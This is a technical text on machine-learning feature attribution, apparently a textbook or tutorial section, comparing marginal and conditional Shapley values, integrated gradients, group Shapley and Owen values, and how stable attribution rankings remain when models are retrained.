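Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls the conditional version fundamentally unsound. Suppose x1 causes x2 in the worked case. A method that reveals causes before their effects would reveal x1 first and give it 1, leaving 0 for x2. If x2 causes x1 instead, x2 comes first and gets 0.9, leaving 0.1 for x1. The conditional Shapley values, 0.55 for x1 and 0.45 for x2, are the averages of these two answers. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version averages two incompatible causal assumptions,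 even when both are false because a third factor drives x1 and x2.

This derivation is correct, but it is an objection to the conditional version only if someone reads its numbers as effects. If they are read as a division of information, 0.45 means that x2 alone would have predicted most of the output, and so would x1. Rozenfeld also describes the marginal version's problems as practical ones, caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation, which better methods could at least partly fix. That is less convincing for exact copies, because no amount of data from the same source will contain a row in which they differ.

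### The objection from off-data inputs

Aas, Jullum and Løland reached the opposite conclusion in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2021). According to the summary in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), they object that the marginal version evaluates a model at points that never occur in the data and can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated inputs. For example, with the weights (3, −2), it explains a prediction of 1 as two large opposing effects, 3 and −2, which never appear separately on real rows.

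Some off-data inputs are impossible, like the records of pregnant men that permutation can create. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model whose third input is calculated as x1·x2. Fixing x1 and x2 while drawing the third input from its overall distribution almost always gives a third value that doesn't equal x1·x2.

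Unrealistic rows matter more when someone wants to mislead an auditor. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated illegally on realistic rows but behaved differently on the artificial rows that a common Shapley method generates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair. Even when nobody intends to deceive, a network that extrapolates badly distorts both marginal attributions and permutation tests, because both evaluate it on unrealistic rows.

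### What the conditional version requires

Kumar and colleagues also criticise the conditional version, first because it is hard to calculate. It requires the distribution of the missing inputs given every possible set of available ones, and 20 inputs have about a million such sets. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this work for linear models by assuming that the inputs are jointly normal, which makes each missing input's expected value a weighted sum of the available ones. They also found that estimates from random samples of the sets converge more slowly as correlation rises. For nonlinear models, the analyst has to fit a separate model of the inputs, and any errors in it carry over to the attributions.

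The second problem is that conditional credit, even when calculated perfectly, depends on which inputs the analyst includes in the explanation, whether or not the model uses them. Suppose A and B are independent, each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs A·B. When both are 1, the prediction is 1. Knowing either input alone leaves the expected output at 0, so each gets a credit of 0.5.

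If we add C, an exact copy of B that the model ignores, A receives the credit in every order in which B or C comes before it, which is two thirds of the orders. B receives it only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The credits become 0.67 for A and 0.17 each for B and C. The model and the prediction have not changed, yet A now has more credit, and B and C together have only 0.33, less than B had alone.

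Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for a general model. They point out that if B is a protected characteristic and C is an innocuous input that happens to match it, two auditors can report different figures for B because only one of them listed C as an input.

One proposed remedy is to average over only some of the orders. If the analyst knows that B determines C, the calculation can use only the orders in which B comes before C. C then gets no credit, but A still gets 0.67 and B only 0.33, because A completes the product in two of the three remaining orders. This method requires causal knowledge, and a different causal assumption would give different credits.

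### Choosing a version by purpose

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments to support their view that the choice depends on the application. The first concerned applicants who want to lower a model's estimate of their credit risk. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, and ranked each applicant's inputs by each version of the Shapley value in turn. They then replaced up to ten inputs with their averages, in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking.

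This result follows almost directly from the design. The log odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the inputs, so setting one input to its average lowers them by exactly that input's marginal credit. The experiment still shows that an applicant who relies on conditional credit may change an input the model doesn't use, though it doesn't show that an applicant could change one input without changing the others.

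In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for genes that affect a drug's action. They took real measurements of gene activity from patients with a form of leukaemia and simulated the drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by average absolute credit. At each position in the ranking, the conditional version had found more of the 40 genes than the marginal version. When the lasso selected the wrong one of several correlated genes, the conditional version could still credit the others, which is useful for choosing genes to test in the laboratory.

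They also spread the credit by fitting an elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the lasso's, and applying the marginal version to it. The elastic net spread weight over correlated genes, so the marginal credits were spread as well. A researcher who wants this outcome can therefore change the model instead of the attribution method.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, argue that the same formula may need different explanations for different uses. In both of their examples, the model outputs x1 and ignores a correlated x2. In the court example, x1 is a criminal record, x2 is race and the output is the predicted risk of reoffending. They argue that the record should get all the credit, since the model does not use race. In the hospital example, x1 is a high heart rate, x2 is obesity and the output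 is the risk of a heart attack. They want obesity to get some credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate.

An auditor in the court case may want to know whether the criminal record acts as a stand-in for race, and marginal credit can't reveal that. Chen and colleagues mention that conditional credit can be used to detect such stand-ins, but add that a simple correlation analysis would also work. In the hospital case, the advice to lose weight is sound only if obesity raises the heart rate, but conditional credit would be the same if a third condition caused both. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would give more intuitive explanations, but use correlations because causal knowledge is often unavailable.

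They propose reporting conditional credit in two parts. Each time an input is added, the first part is the change in expected output from setting that input while leaving the distribution of the missing inputs unchanged. The second part is the further change from updating that distribution. In the worked case with a correlation of 0.9, all of x1's 0.55 is in the first part and all of x2's 0.45 is in the second, which shows that x2's credit comes only from its correlation with x1. The first parts add up to 0.55 rather than the full prediction, so they are not the marginal Shapley values.

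Sarpong and Commey also say the two sides of the dispute are answering different questions. In their taxonomy, the marginal version describes how the prediction would change if someone forced an input to a reference value, and the conditional version describes how the expected prediction changes after someone observes the input. They recommend that every report name the version it uses. This matters because software does not always compute what its documentation defines. Kumar and colleagues list KernelSHAP, a general-purpose method in the SHAP library, as defined by conditional expectations but calculated with marginal ones. TreeSHAP, the library's method for decision trees, offers both a marginal option and one that approximates the conditional version from the training rows in each branch.

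The purpose of an explanation usually determines which version to use. Someone checking what a network computes needs the marginal version, along with a warning that it can evaluate the network on inputs unlike the data. The conditional version can show which inputs carry the information, but not which of two copies the network uses.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

For neural networks, the attribution that takes the least computation is the gradient of the output with respect to each input, which is the slope of the output when only that input changes slightly. In the model a·x1 + b·x2, the gradients are a and b. If x1 and x2 are exact copies, training could produce gradients of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. The gradient describes the fitted function and doesn't measure how the inputs vary together.

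Redundancy can also make both inputs' gradients zero. Suppose the output is x1 + x2, capped at 1, and both inputs equal 1. Either input alone would reach the cap, so a small change in one has no effect and both gradients are 0. Yet the output would fall to 0 if both inputs were set to 0.

*Integrated gradients* avoids this by adding up slopes along a path. The analyst chooses a *baseline*, a reference input x′ that represents the absence of information, such as all zeros. The credit for input i is

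IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the example. The integral is the average slope for input i along this line. In the capped model with a baseline of (0, 0), both slopes are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each input gets a credit of 0.5. The credits always add up to the output for the example minus the output for the baseline.

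In a linear model, integrated gradients with the average input as its baseline gives the same credits as the marginal Shapley value. It therefore divides credit between redundant inputs in the same way, even if the path from the baseline to the input stays within the data. With exact copies, a line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes only through points where x1 = x2. But the slope for x1 measures the effect of changing x1 while x2 stays fixed, which moves off that line. With weights of 3 and −2, the two inputs still get credits of 3 and −2.

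The path also often leaves the data. If x2 = x1², a line from (0, 0) to (2, 4) passes through (1, 2), although every real row with x1 = 1 has x2 = 1. Sarpong and Commey warn that training data do not constrain the model's slopes there. The outputs at the two ends of the path fix the total credit, but how it is divided among the inputs depends on the path taken.

The credit each input receives also depends on the baseline. In one of Sarpong and Commey's examples, the model outputs x1·x2 and both inputs equal 1. Each input gets 0.5 with a baseline of (0, 0), but x2 gets the full 1 with a baseline of (1, 0), because only x2 differs from its baseline value. For the same reason, a black baseline for photographs gives no credit to black pixels, however much the network depends on them.

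Averaging the credits over many baselines drawn from the data makes the result depend less on one arbitrary baseline, but the paths can still leave the data. For example, when x2 = x1², the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are both realistic, but the straight line between them passes through (0, 1), which is not.

### Dilution by copies

The ranking can mislead even an analyst who has chosen a version. Suppose x1 to x4 are exact copies, x5 is independent of them, and all five have mean zero. The model outputs x1 + 0.6·x5, and every input equals 1 in the example to explain. The prediction is 1.6, with 1 coming from the information in the copies and 0.6 from x5.

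Under the conditional version, the first copy added reveals the value of x1 and raises the expected output by 1. The other three then add nothing. Each copy comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 0.25. The independent input always adds 0.6, so it ranks first, although the four copies together contribute 1. It would also rank first with only two copies, since each would get 0.5.

The marginal version gives a credit of 1 to x1 and 0 to the other copies, so it ranks x1 first here. But it dilutes credit in the same way if training has spread the weight across the copies. A model with a weight of 0.25 on each copy makes identical predictions on the data, and its marginal credits are 0.25 for each copy and 0.6 for x5. Averaging marginal credits over retrained models that use different copies would also dilute the credit.

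Dilution is a problem for anyone who keeps only the highest-ranked inputs. In this example, dropping every input with a credit below 0.3 would remove all four copies and lose the larger part of the prediction.

### Group Shapley values

The direct remedy is to credit the copies as a unit. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The analyst first divides the inputs into groups that don't overlap, for instance by the clustering methods described earlier. The ordinary Shapley formula is then applied to the groups instead of the individual inputs, so all members of a group are added at the same time.

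With the groups {x1, x2, x3, x4} and {x5}, the calculation requires only four values of v: 0 with no group available, 1 with the copies, 0.6 with x5, and 1.6 with both. The copies get ½·(1 − 0) + ½·(1.6 − 0.6) = 1, and x5 gets ½·(0.6 − 0) + ½·(1.6 − 1) = 0.6. The ranking now matches the contributions.

Grouping also makes the two versions agree in this example. The copies are independent of x5, so the marginal and conditional v are equal for every set of groups. The group's credit also doesn't depend on how the model splits weight among the copies. Weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the same group credit as 0.25 on each, or as 3, −2, 0 and 0. If the groups are correlated with each other, all three problems return at the group level.

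Fewer units make the calculation cheaper as well. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 possible sets, and five groups have 32.

Adding up ordinary Shapley values within each group fails when inputs interact, although it gives the right total in the example with four copies. For the model A·B, where C is a copy of B that the model ignores, the conditional credits of B and C add up to 0.33. Treated as a single input, the group {B, C} gets 0.5, the same as B had before the copy was added.

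Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, found a similar failure without any conditional distributions. Their model predicts the probability of default from the number of payments less than three months late, the number more than three months late, and a third input. It adds the first number, twice the second and the third input, subtracts 10, and converts the result to a probability. In their example, the inputs are 0, 40 and 20, and zeros replace missing inputs. The second and third inputs can each bring the probability close to 1 alone, so each gets about 0.5 of credit. The first input gets none because its value is already zero, so the two late-payment inputs together get about 0.5.

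A bank could record the same history as the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. Both are 40 for this applicant. A model with adjusted weights gives the same prediction, but each of the three inputs is now enough on its own and gets about 0.33, so the two late-payment inputs together get 0.67. The group Shapley value is 0.5 under both ways of recording the history. *Why Groups Matter* proves that summed integrated gradients also stay the same under this kind of linear re-encoding.

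### Owen values

A group Shapley value assigns credit to a group as a whole, and the *Owen value* divides that credit among the group's members. To compute it, we take the groups in random order and reveal all the members of one group, one at a time in random order, before going on to the next. Each input's credit is the average change in v when it is revealed, as before. With the ordinary Shapley value, by contrast, inputs from outside a group can be revealed between its members.

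Under the conditional version, the group of four copies can come before or after x5. In either order, the first copy adds 1 and the rest add nothing. Each copy comes first a quarter of the time, so it gets 0.25, and x5 gets 0.6. These credits equal the ordinary Shapley values because the copies do not interact with x5. The Owen value therefore does not prevent dilution in a ranking of single inputs, but it does ensure that the members' credits add up to the group's.

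Owen values and ordinary Shapley values differ when the groups interact. In the model A·B with C as a copy of B, the conditional Owen values are 0.5 for A and 0.25 each for B and C, while the ordinary Shapley values are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. With Owen values, adding C reduces only B's credit.

The analyst still has to choose between marginal and conditional expectations to divide credit within the group. If the model uses only x1, marginal expectations give x1 all the group's credit and the other three copies none.

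Both methods also depend on how the analyst draws the groups, as the example with four copies shows under the conditional version:

| Grouping | Group Shapley values | Owen values of x1, x2, x3, x4 |
|---|---|---|
| All copies together, x5 alone | 1 and 0.6 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Two pairs of copies, x5 alone | 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| x1, x2 and x3 together, x4 alone, x5 alone | 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17, 0.50 |

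Splitting the copies into two pairs makes x5 rank first again. Leaving x4 out of the group gives it three times as much credit as each of the other copies, although all four carry the same information. Naudot and colleagues prove that the Owen value does not guarantee equal credit to equivalent inputs in different groups. They also warn against comparing scores from different groupings, because each grouping defines a new problem. A group may score highly because its members have a strong joint effect or because it contains several inputs that matter individually.

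In photographs, the groups are usually regions. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, criticise two common ways of choosing these regions. Rectangular blocks can cut an object into pieces, and regions based on colour and distance can merge parts of an object with its background. They instead start from detected edges and build a hierarchy of smaller regions inside larger ones, and they report more precise attributions than either common method gives. Regions that follow an object's outline are easier for people to interpret, but the network may have used a pattern that crosses the outline, and grouping by object would then divide that pattern's credit.

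### Opposing effects within a group

A group of inputs can matter less than any of its members, because the members' contributions can cancel. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, studied this in models that add up a separate curve for each input, plus terms for some pairs. They measure an input's importance by the average absolute height of its curve over the data. For a group, they add the members' curve heights in each row, then average the absolute values of these sums. In a model without pair terms, the centred height of a curve equals the input's marginal Shapley value, so the group's score is the average absolute value of its group Shapley value.

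To measure the importance of a group of inputs, it is essential to add their effects in each row before taking absolute values and averaging over rows. Suppose two inputs have mean zero, variance one and a normal distribution. If they are exact copies and the model gives each a weight of 0.5, each has an importance of 0.40 and the pair has 0.80. If the weights are instead 1 and −1, each input has an importance of 0.80 whatever the correlation. The pair then has an importance of 1.13 if the inputs are independent, 0.36 if their correlation is 0.9, and 0 if they are exact copies, because the effects of exact copies cancel in every row.

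Bosschieter and colleagues observed this pattern in simulations with a million rows. They suggest age and medication as a real example, since older patients have a higher risk but also take more medication, which lowers it. The group can then have a low score even though changing age alone would have a large effect on the prediction, so an analyst should also look at the individual scores.

In their medical data, by contrast, the scores of single inputs understate the importance of a group. One dataset covered 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents, and the model predicted a measure of depressive symptoms from 154 inputs in nine groups. The most important group covered life events and trauma, but only five of its inputs were among the 20 most important single inputs. Many of the group's inputs were closely related, such as counts of events sorted by whether they were chronic, whether they were controllable,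 and whether they were positive or negative. Five of the nine groups scored higher than the best single input, emotional stability.

The second dataset covered 105,336 patients who had a hip replacement, of whom 0.3% died within 90 days. A group of community factors, including local income, education and internet access, had about eight times the importance of race and more importance than age and sex combined. This comparison needs care because the community group contains many inputs, while race, age and sex are single inputs. Community factors may also be correlated with race, so part of their importance could reflect information they share with it.

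The results depend on the model too. Bosschieter and colleagues used a type of additive model that divides shared information evenly among highly correlated inputs, which is partly why individual inputs in a correlated group scored low. Another additive model might put all the weight on one input in the group. That input would then rank highly on its own, while the group's score would stay about the same.

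### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How does the output respond to a very small change in this input alone? | Gradient |
| How much does this input's value contribute to what the fitted model computes? | Marginal Shapley value, or integrated gradients with a stated baseline |
| How much does observing this input tell someone about the output? | Conditional Shapley value, with a list of the inputs included |
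| How much do several redundant inputs contribute together? | Group Shapley value |
| How does a group's credit divide among its members? | Owen value, with the grouping and the version stated |
| Would changing this input in the world change the outcome? | None of these; an experiment or causal knowledge |

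## How to check whether an explanation survives retraining

An attribution describes one trained network, but someone who reads that income was the main driver of a credit score will probably expect that to hold after the next update. Another network trained on the same data may be just as accurate while relying on different inputs. To test the expectation, the analyst has to retrain the model several times, recalculate the attributions each time and count how often their order changes.

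### Rashomon sets and underspecification

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term *Rashomon effect* in 2001 for situations where many models predict equally well but describe the data differently. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Fisher and colleagues later formalized the idea by defining the Rashomon set. Given a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, the set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most the reference model's plus ε.

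In the example with two exact copies, the squared error of the model a·x1 + b·x2 is (a + b − 1)² when the copies have variance one. With a tolerance of 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every pair of weights whose sum lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The weight on x1 can be any number, so requiring accuracy does not limit x1's attribution.

Nobody can list all the networks in such a set, so researchers train a pool of them and keep the accurate ones. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, did this with models that identify which object in a driving scene caused a car's action. They kept every model that reached 95% of the best performance, which left all 100 of their boosted-tree models but only 32 of 116 neural networks.

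Such a pool contains only models that the training method tends to reach. The weights (3, −2) belong to the Rashomon set of the two-copies example, but gradient descent from weights near zero would never produce them. A pool is therefore useful for predicting the result of the next retraining, but it is likely to miss the most extreme explanation that the data allow.

A training pipeline is *underspecified* if it can return models that have the same accuracy on held-out data but behave differently in use. Caraker and colleagues credit D'Amour and colleagues with demonstrating underspecification in 2022, and treat unstable attributions as one of its consequences. Training from random starting weights is underspecified when two inputs are copies of each other.

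### The impossibility proof

Caraker and colleagues prove that three reasonable demands on a ranking of inputs can conflict. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it never contradicts the order of the attributions in that model. It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model, and *complete* if it orders every pair of inputs, with no ties.

No ranking of inputs can be complete, stable and faithful when equally accurate models order two inputs differently by attribution. Suppose income has the larger attribution in credit model A, and debt has the larger attribution in the equally accurate model B. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models. Putting income first is therefore unfaithful to model B, and putting debt first is unfaithful to model A.

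That completes the proof, which the researchers also verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof requires only two models with opposite orders, regardless of the attribution method, the kind of model or whether the inputs are correlated. Its practical importance therefore depends on how often retraining produces such models.

In some cases retraining never reverses the ranking of two inputs. Ridge regression gives exact copies of an input equal weights in every run, so there is no order to reverse. A deterministic pipeline returns the same model each time if the data stay the same. Caraker and colleagues argue that reversals are otherwise unavoidable when training is random and treats two correlated inputs alike, because each order then occurs in half of all runs. They acknowledge that one step in this argument, that exact ties almost never occur, is informal.

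An explanation of a single model is unstable. A fixed convention, such as always listing income first, is unfaithful, and for interchangeable inputs it contradicts half of the models. Reporting a tie leaves the ranking incomplete, and it is faithful only under the definition above. The paper uses a stricter definition, which requires the ranking to reproduce every difference between a model's attributions. A tie does not do this, so under the stricter definition faithfulness and stability conflict even if the ranking need not be complete.

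### What makes a pair flip

The *flip rate* of two inputs is how often the order of their attributions reverses when the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues measure it either as the share of models with the less common order or as the share of pairs of models that disagree. If income ranks above the other input in 18 of 20 models, the first measure is 10% and the second is 19%. Both are about 50% when the order is random.

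The flip rate is the share of retrained models that rank two inputs in the less common order. If the difference between the two inputs' attributions is roughly normally distributed across these models, with mean Δ and standard deviation σ, the flip rate is about Φ(−|Δ|/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This gives a flip rate of 50% when Δ is zero, 16% when |Δ| equals σ, and 2.3% when |Δ| is twice σ.

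Correlation between inputs raises the flip rate by increasing σ. In the earlier regression, with 100 rows and label noise of 0.5, changing the true weights to 0.6 and 0.4 makes the gap 0.2. With uncorrelated inputs, σ is 0.07 and the order of the fitted weights reverses in 0.2% of samples. Raising the correlation to 0.99 increases σ to 0.71, and the order reverses in 39% of samples.

The ranking of two inputs is unstable when the gap in their importance is small compared with the noise. Caraker and colleagues say that instability also requires correlation, but two uncorrelated inputs with equal true weights would swap places in half of all samples. Similar importance is necessary, as their analysis of 32,581 loans from Lending Club shows. Three pairs of inputs had correlations of at least 0.5, and none was unstable. The borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation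 of 0.86, but age had about three times the attribution.

The researchers also compared the formula with observed flip rates for 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets:

| Mean gap divided by standard deviation | Number of pairs | Predicted flip rate | Observed flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 674 | 40% | 18% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 23% | 23% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 13% | 15% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5% | 5% |
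| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Above 3 | 113 | 0% | 0% |

The formula works well except for the closest pairs, where it predicts more than twice as many flips as occurred.

### Flip rates in real data

Caraker and colleagues ran their most detailed experiments on the 30 breast-tumour measurements from the earlier clustering example, which form 435 pairs. They trained 50 boosted-tree models and 20 small neural networks, and called a pair unstable if its flip rate was above 10%.

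For the networks, they estimated Shapley values with KernelSHAP, which fills in missing inputs from a random sample of background rows. Different samples give slightly different attributions for the same network. To measure this noise, they kept one network fixed and recalculated its attributions 20 times.

| What varied | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees: random seed and data split | 162 (37%) |
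| Boosted trees: random seed only | 102 (23%) |
| Neural networks | 380 (87%) |
| One network, new samples of 50 background rows | 47 (11%) |
| One network, new samples of 200 background rows | 18 (4%) |

Sampling noise explains only a small part of the result for networks. Two inputs, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order had a flip rate of 40% across networks but never changed when the researchers recalculated one network's attributions.

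A more serious problem is that each new seed also assigned different patients to the training and test sets, so the models learned from different data and the attributions were calculated for different people. For the boosted trees, fixing both sets reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102. According to the paper, the splits changed in its experiments generally, so the 87% for networks probably also overstates the effect of the seed alone. The comparison between trees and networks is also uncertain because the Shapley values were exact for trees but estimated for networks.

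The share of unstable pairs also depends on the attribution method. In another comparison on the tumour data, 41% of pairs were unstable with Shapley values and 91% with permutation importance. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable with Shapley values, 175 were also unstable with permutation importance. This overlap is weak evidence of a common cause, because about 164 would be expected by chance if 91% of all pairs are unstable with permutation importance.

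To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more.

They call the 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will usually miss a pair whose true flip rate is only just 10%. But the survey can also overcount, because it counts a whole dataset if even one pair looks unstable. They calculate that a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 20 such pairs, all independent, the chance that at least one would cross it would be 79%. The survey is good evidence that tables with many inputs usually contain some pairs whose order is uncertain, but 68% could be too high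 or too low.

### Why a significant gap can still flip

Caraker and colleagues also propose a test of whether a pair is stable. After training M models, the analyst divides the mean gap between the two attributions by its standard error:

Z = |mean difference| / (s / √M)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the differences across models. The paper treats a pair as stable if Z is at least 1.96, and states that such a pair has a flip rate of at most 2.5%, apart from a correction for the limited number of models.

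The paper's formula contradicts this. Since Z is about √M times the ratio |Δ|/σ, the flip rate for a single model is Φ(−Z/√M). With M = 25 models and Z = 1.96, that is Φ(−0.39), or about 35%. The observed rate may be lower because the formula overestimates flips for close pairs, but even the 18% measured for the closest pairs is far above 2.5%.

If the measured gap is correct, the 2.5% figure is the chance that the *average* of another 25 models will have the opposite order. Training more models makes this average more precise, so Z grows even though each new model is as likely to reverse the order as before. With enough models, any gap other than zero will pass the test. To keep the flip rate of a single model below 2.5%, Z must be at least 1.96·√M, which is 4.4 for five models and 9.8 for 25.

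The paper also offers a quick check that uses only one boosted-tree model and compares how many of its trees use each input. On the tumour data, the check flagged 49 pairs, and 46 of them were unstable. Those 46 were only 27% of all the unstable pairs, so passing the check is weak evidence of stability. The recommended workflow still treats a single model's attributions as reliable if the check flags nothing.

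### What averaging can settle

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each input's attribution over independently trained models, a method they call DASH. Suppose the gap between two inputs' attributions has mean Δ and standard deviation σ across models. Averaging over M models reduces the random variation between seeds to σ/√M and leaves the mean gap unchanged. Ranking the two inputs correctly with 95% probability takes about 2.71·σ²/Δ² models, which is 11 if Δ is half of σ but 120 if Δ is only 0.15 times σ.

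Worst perimeter and worst area have a ratio of about 0.15. Their order flipped at a rate of 45% with single models, 45% with averages of ten and 30% with averages of 25. The rate fell to zero with averages of 50, but the researchers had only 50 models in total, so they had no second average to compare. By their formula, an average of 50 new models would have the wrong order about 14% of the time.

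Averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate to below 1% in one simulation, which is the figure given in the paper's summary, but the rate was between 3% and 4% in another. On real data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate of one pair in a German credit dataset from 40% to zero. In a Taiwanese dataset with six monthly bill amounts, the mean flip rate for correlated pairs was 4% after averaging, but one pair still had a flip rate of 16%.

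If two inputs are exactly equal in importance, averaging can't settle their order. The average gap shrinks toward zero as M grows, but it is still equally likely to be positive or negative. Caraker and colleagues prove that the averages tie exactly in a balanced pool, where each input dominates equally often, but a real pool of 25 models will rarely be balanced. An analyst therefore needs an explicit rule for when to report a tie, because sorting the averages will put the two inputs in an arbitrary order.

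Averaging over seeds also can't show how much an explanation depends on the particular training sample. Least-squares regression has no random seed, so retraining on the same rows gives the same weights and the flip rate is zero. Yet in the example with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a correlation of 0.99, fitting to a new sample would put the weights in the wrong order 39% of the time. In a network, too, chance patterns in the training rows can favour one of two redundant inputs, and an average over many seeds will still favour that input.

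### Changing the seed, the model class or the chosen model

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness in training. They trained three pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights in the first, only the order of the training examples in the second, and only the neurons that dropout switched off in the third. A fourth pool varied all three. They then took pairs of accurate networks that predicted the same class for the same example and measured how many of the highest-ranked inputs their attributions shared.

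On three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally reduced this overlap the most, and varying everything at once gave similar results. On two image datasets, the sources of randomness differed much less in their effect. The tabular experiments used small networks with two hidden layers and the image experiments used ResNet-20, so either the data or the architecture could explain the difference.

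The number of accurate models was a poor guide to how much their explanations varied. On tabular data, varying the starting weights usually left fewer networks within a given tolerance of the best one, but those networks agreed less about which inputs mattered. A pipeline that almost always reaches the same accuracy can therefore produce unstable attributions, so the analyst has to measure their stability directly.

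Switching to another kind of model can also change an explanation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four types of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets and compared their Shapley values on test cases where all five predicted the same class. In 76.8% of comparisons, at least one of the top three inputs differed. Attribution ranks had an average correlation of 0.68 between pairs of tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

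In the 76.8% figure, two explanations count as different even if only their third and fourth inputs are swapped. The models in this experiment also only had to agree on the class of the case being explained, although the paper calls them prediction-equivalent. One model could have given that class a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99, and they could have disagreed about other cases. Some of the differences in explanation therefore reflect differences in what the models predict.

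Thackshanaramana also retrained XGBoost, a boosted-tree library, with different seeds on the same data. The attributions had a rank correlation of exactly 1, and Thackshanaramana took this as proof that random variation in training explains none of the disagreement. But Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost returns identical models for every seed unless it samples rows or columns at random. The default settings used in the experiment don't do this, so it may have compared identical models.

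For neural networks in the same study, by contrast, the rank correlation was below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons between two networks, and in 47% to 49% of comparisons between a network and another kind of model. Retraining a network can therefore cause, by itself, much of the disagreement seen when switching to another kind of model.

This freedom also allows misuse. An analyst can train many models and report the accurate one whose explanation is most convenient, a practice called *x-hacking*. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) measured how much this is possible with AutoGluon and H2O, two automated tools that train many models and return the best. For each of 28 datasets, they found the input that ranked among the k most important in the largest share of near-optimal models. Their score is one minus that share.

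H2O had higher scores than AutoGluon at every tolerance. This may be partly because the researchers measured importance by permutation for all AutoGluon models but used a weight-based measure for H2O's neural networks. The score can also miss much x-hacking. If every near-optimal model has income among its top three inputs, the score is 0, and Woźnica and colleagues conclude that no manipulation is possible. But the other two inputs could differ in every model, and the analyst could still choose among those models.

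### A procedure for testing an explanation

An analyst can combine these checks as follows:

1. Before looking at any explanation, decide how accurate a model must be to count, which attribution method to use, and how high a flip rate can be before a pair counts as tied.
2. Fix the training rows, the rows to explain and any background rows. Train at least 25 models that differ only in their random seed, and keep those that are accurate enough.
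3. Recalculate the attributions of one or two fixed models several times to measure the noise of the estimator. If the order of important inputs changes, use larger samples until it rarely does.
4. Calculate attributions for every model, both for single inputs and for groups of redundant inputs. For each pair, record the mean gap, its standard deviation and the flip rate.
5. Average the attributions, and report pairs above the chosen flip rate as ties.
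6. If the claim extends beyond this dataset, repeat the process on resampled training rows. If it extends to other kinds of model, include them.

The number of models limits what the analyst can conclude. If all 25 models agree on the order of two inputs, the true flip rate could still be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level. If the analyst trains only five models and they all agree, it could be as high as 45%, so five retrainings can't rule out a serious problem, though they can reveal one.

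Suppose that 25 credit models give income a larger attribution than debt by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the mean gap is 0.02, so Z is 2.5 and the average favours income fairly clearly. But the formula gives a single model a 31% chance of having the opposite order, and 8 of the 25 models do. The analyst should report both that income is slightly more important on average and that the next model may rank debt higher.

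The analyst should check every pair of inputs, not only the highly correlated ones, because attributions for all the inputs are already available and correlation misses some redundancy. If three inputs have average attributions of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.24, the middle one may tie with each of the others while those two keep the same order in every model. Listing the uncertain pairs is then clearer than giving all three inputs the same rank.

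Averaging can dilute the credit of redundant inputs, so the report should also include their attribution as a group, calculated within each model before averaging. Apicella and colleagues also recommend publishing a measure of spread with any average, such as the standard deviation or how often each input appears among the top k. The spread matters when, for example, half the models use only x1 and the other half use only x2, because the average then gives each input half the credit, which isn't true of any of the models.

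### When the question is about one model

Averaging attributions across retrained models gives the wrong answer when someone asks why a particular model made a decision. Suppose x1 and x2 are copies of the same input, and the deployed model gives them weights of 1 and 0, while half of the retrained models have the reverse. The average attribution credits both inputs equally. But changing x2 would not affect the deployed model's output, so an auditor or an engineer looking for a fault needs that model's own attribution.

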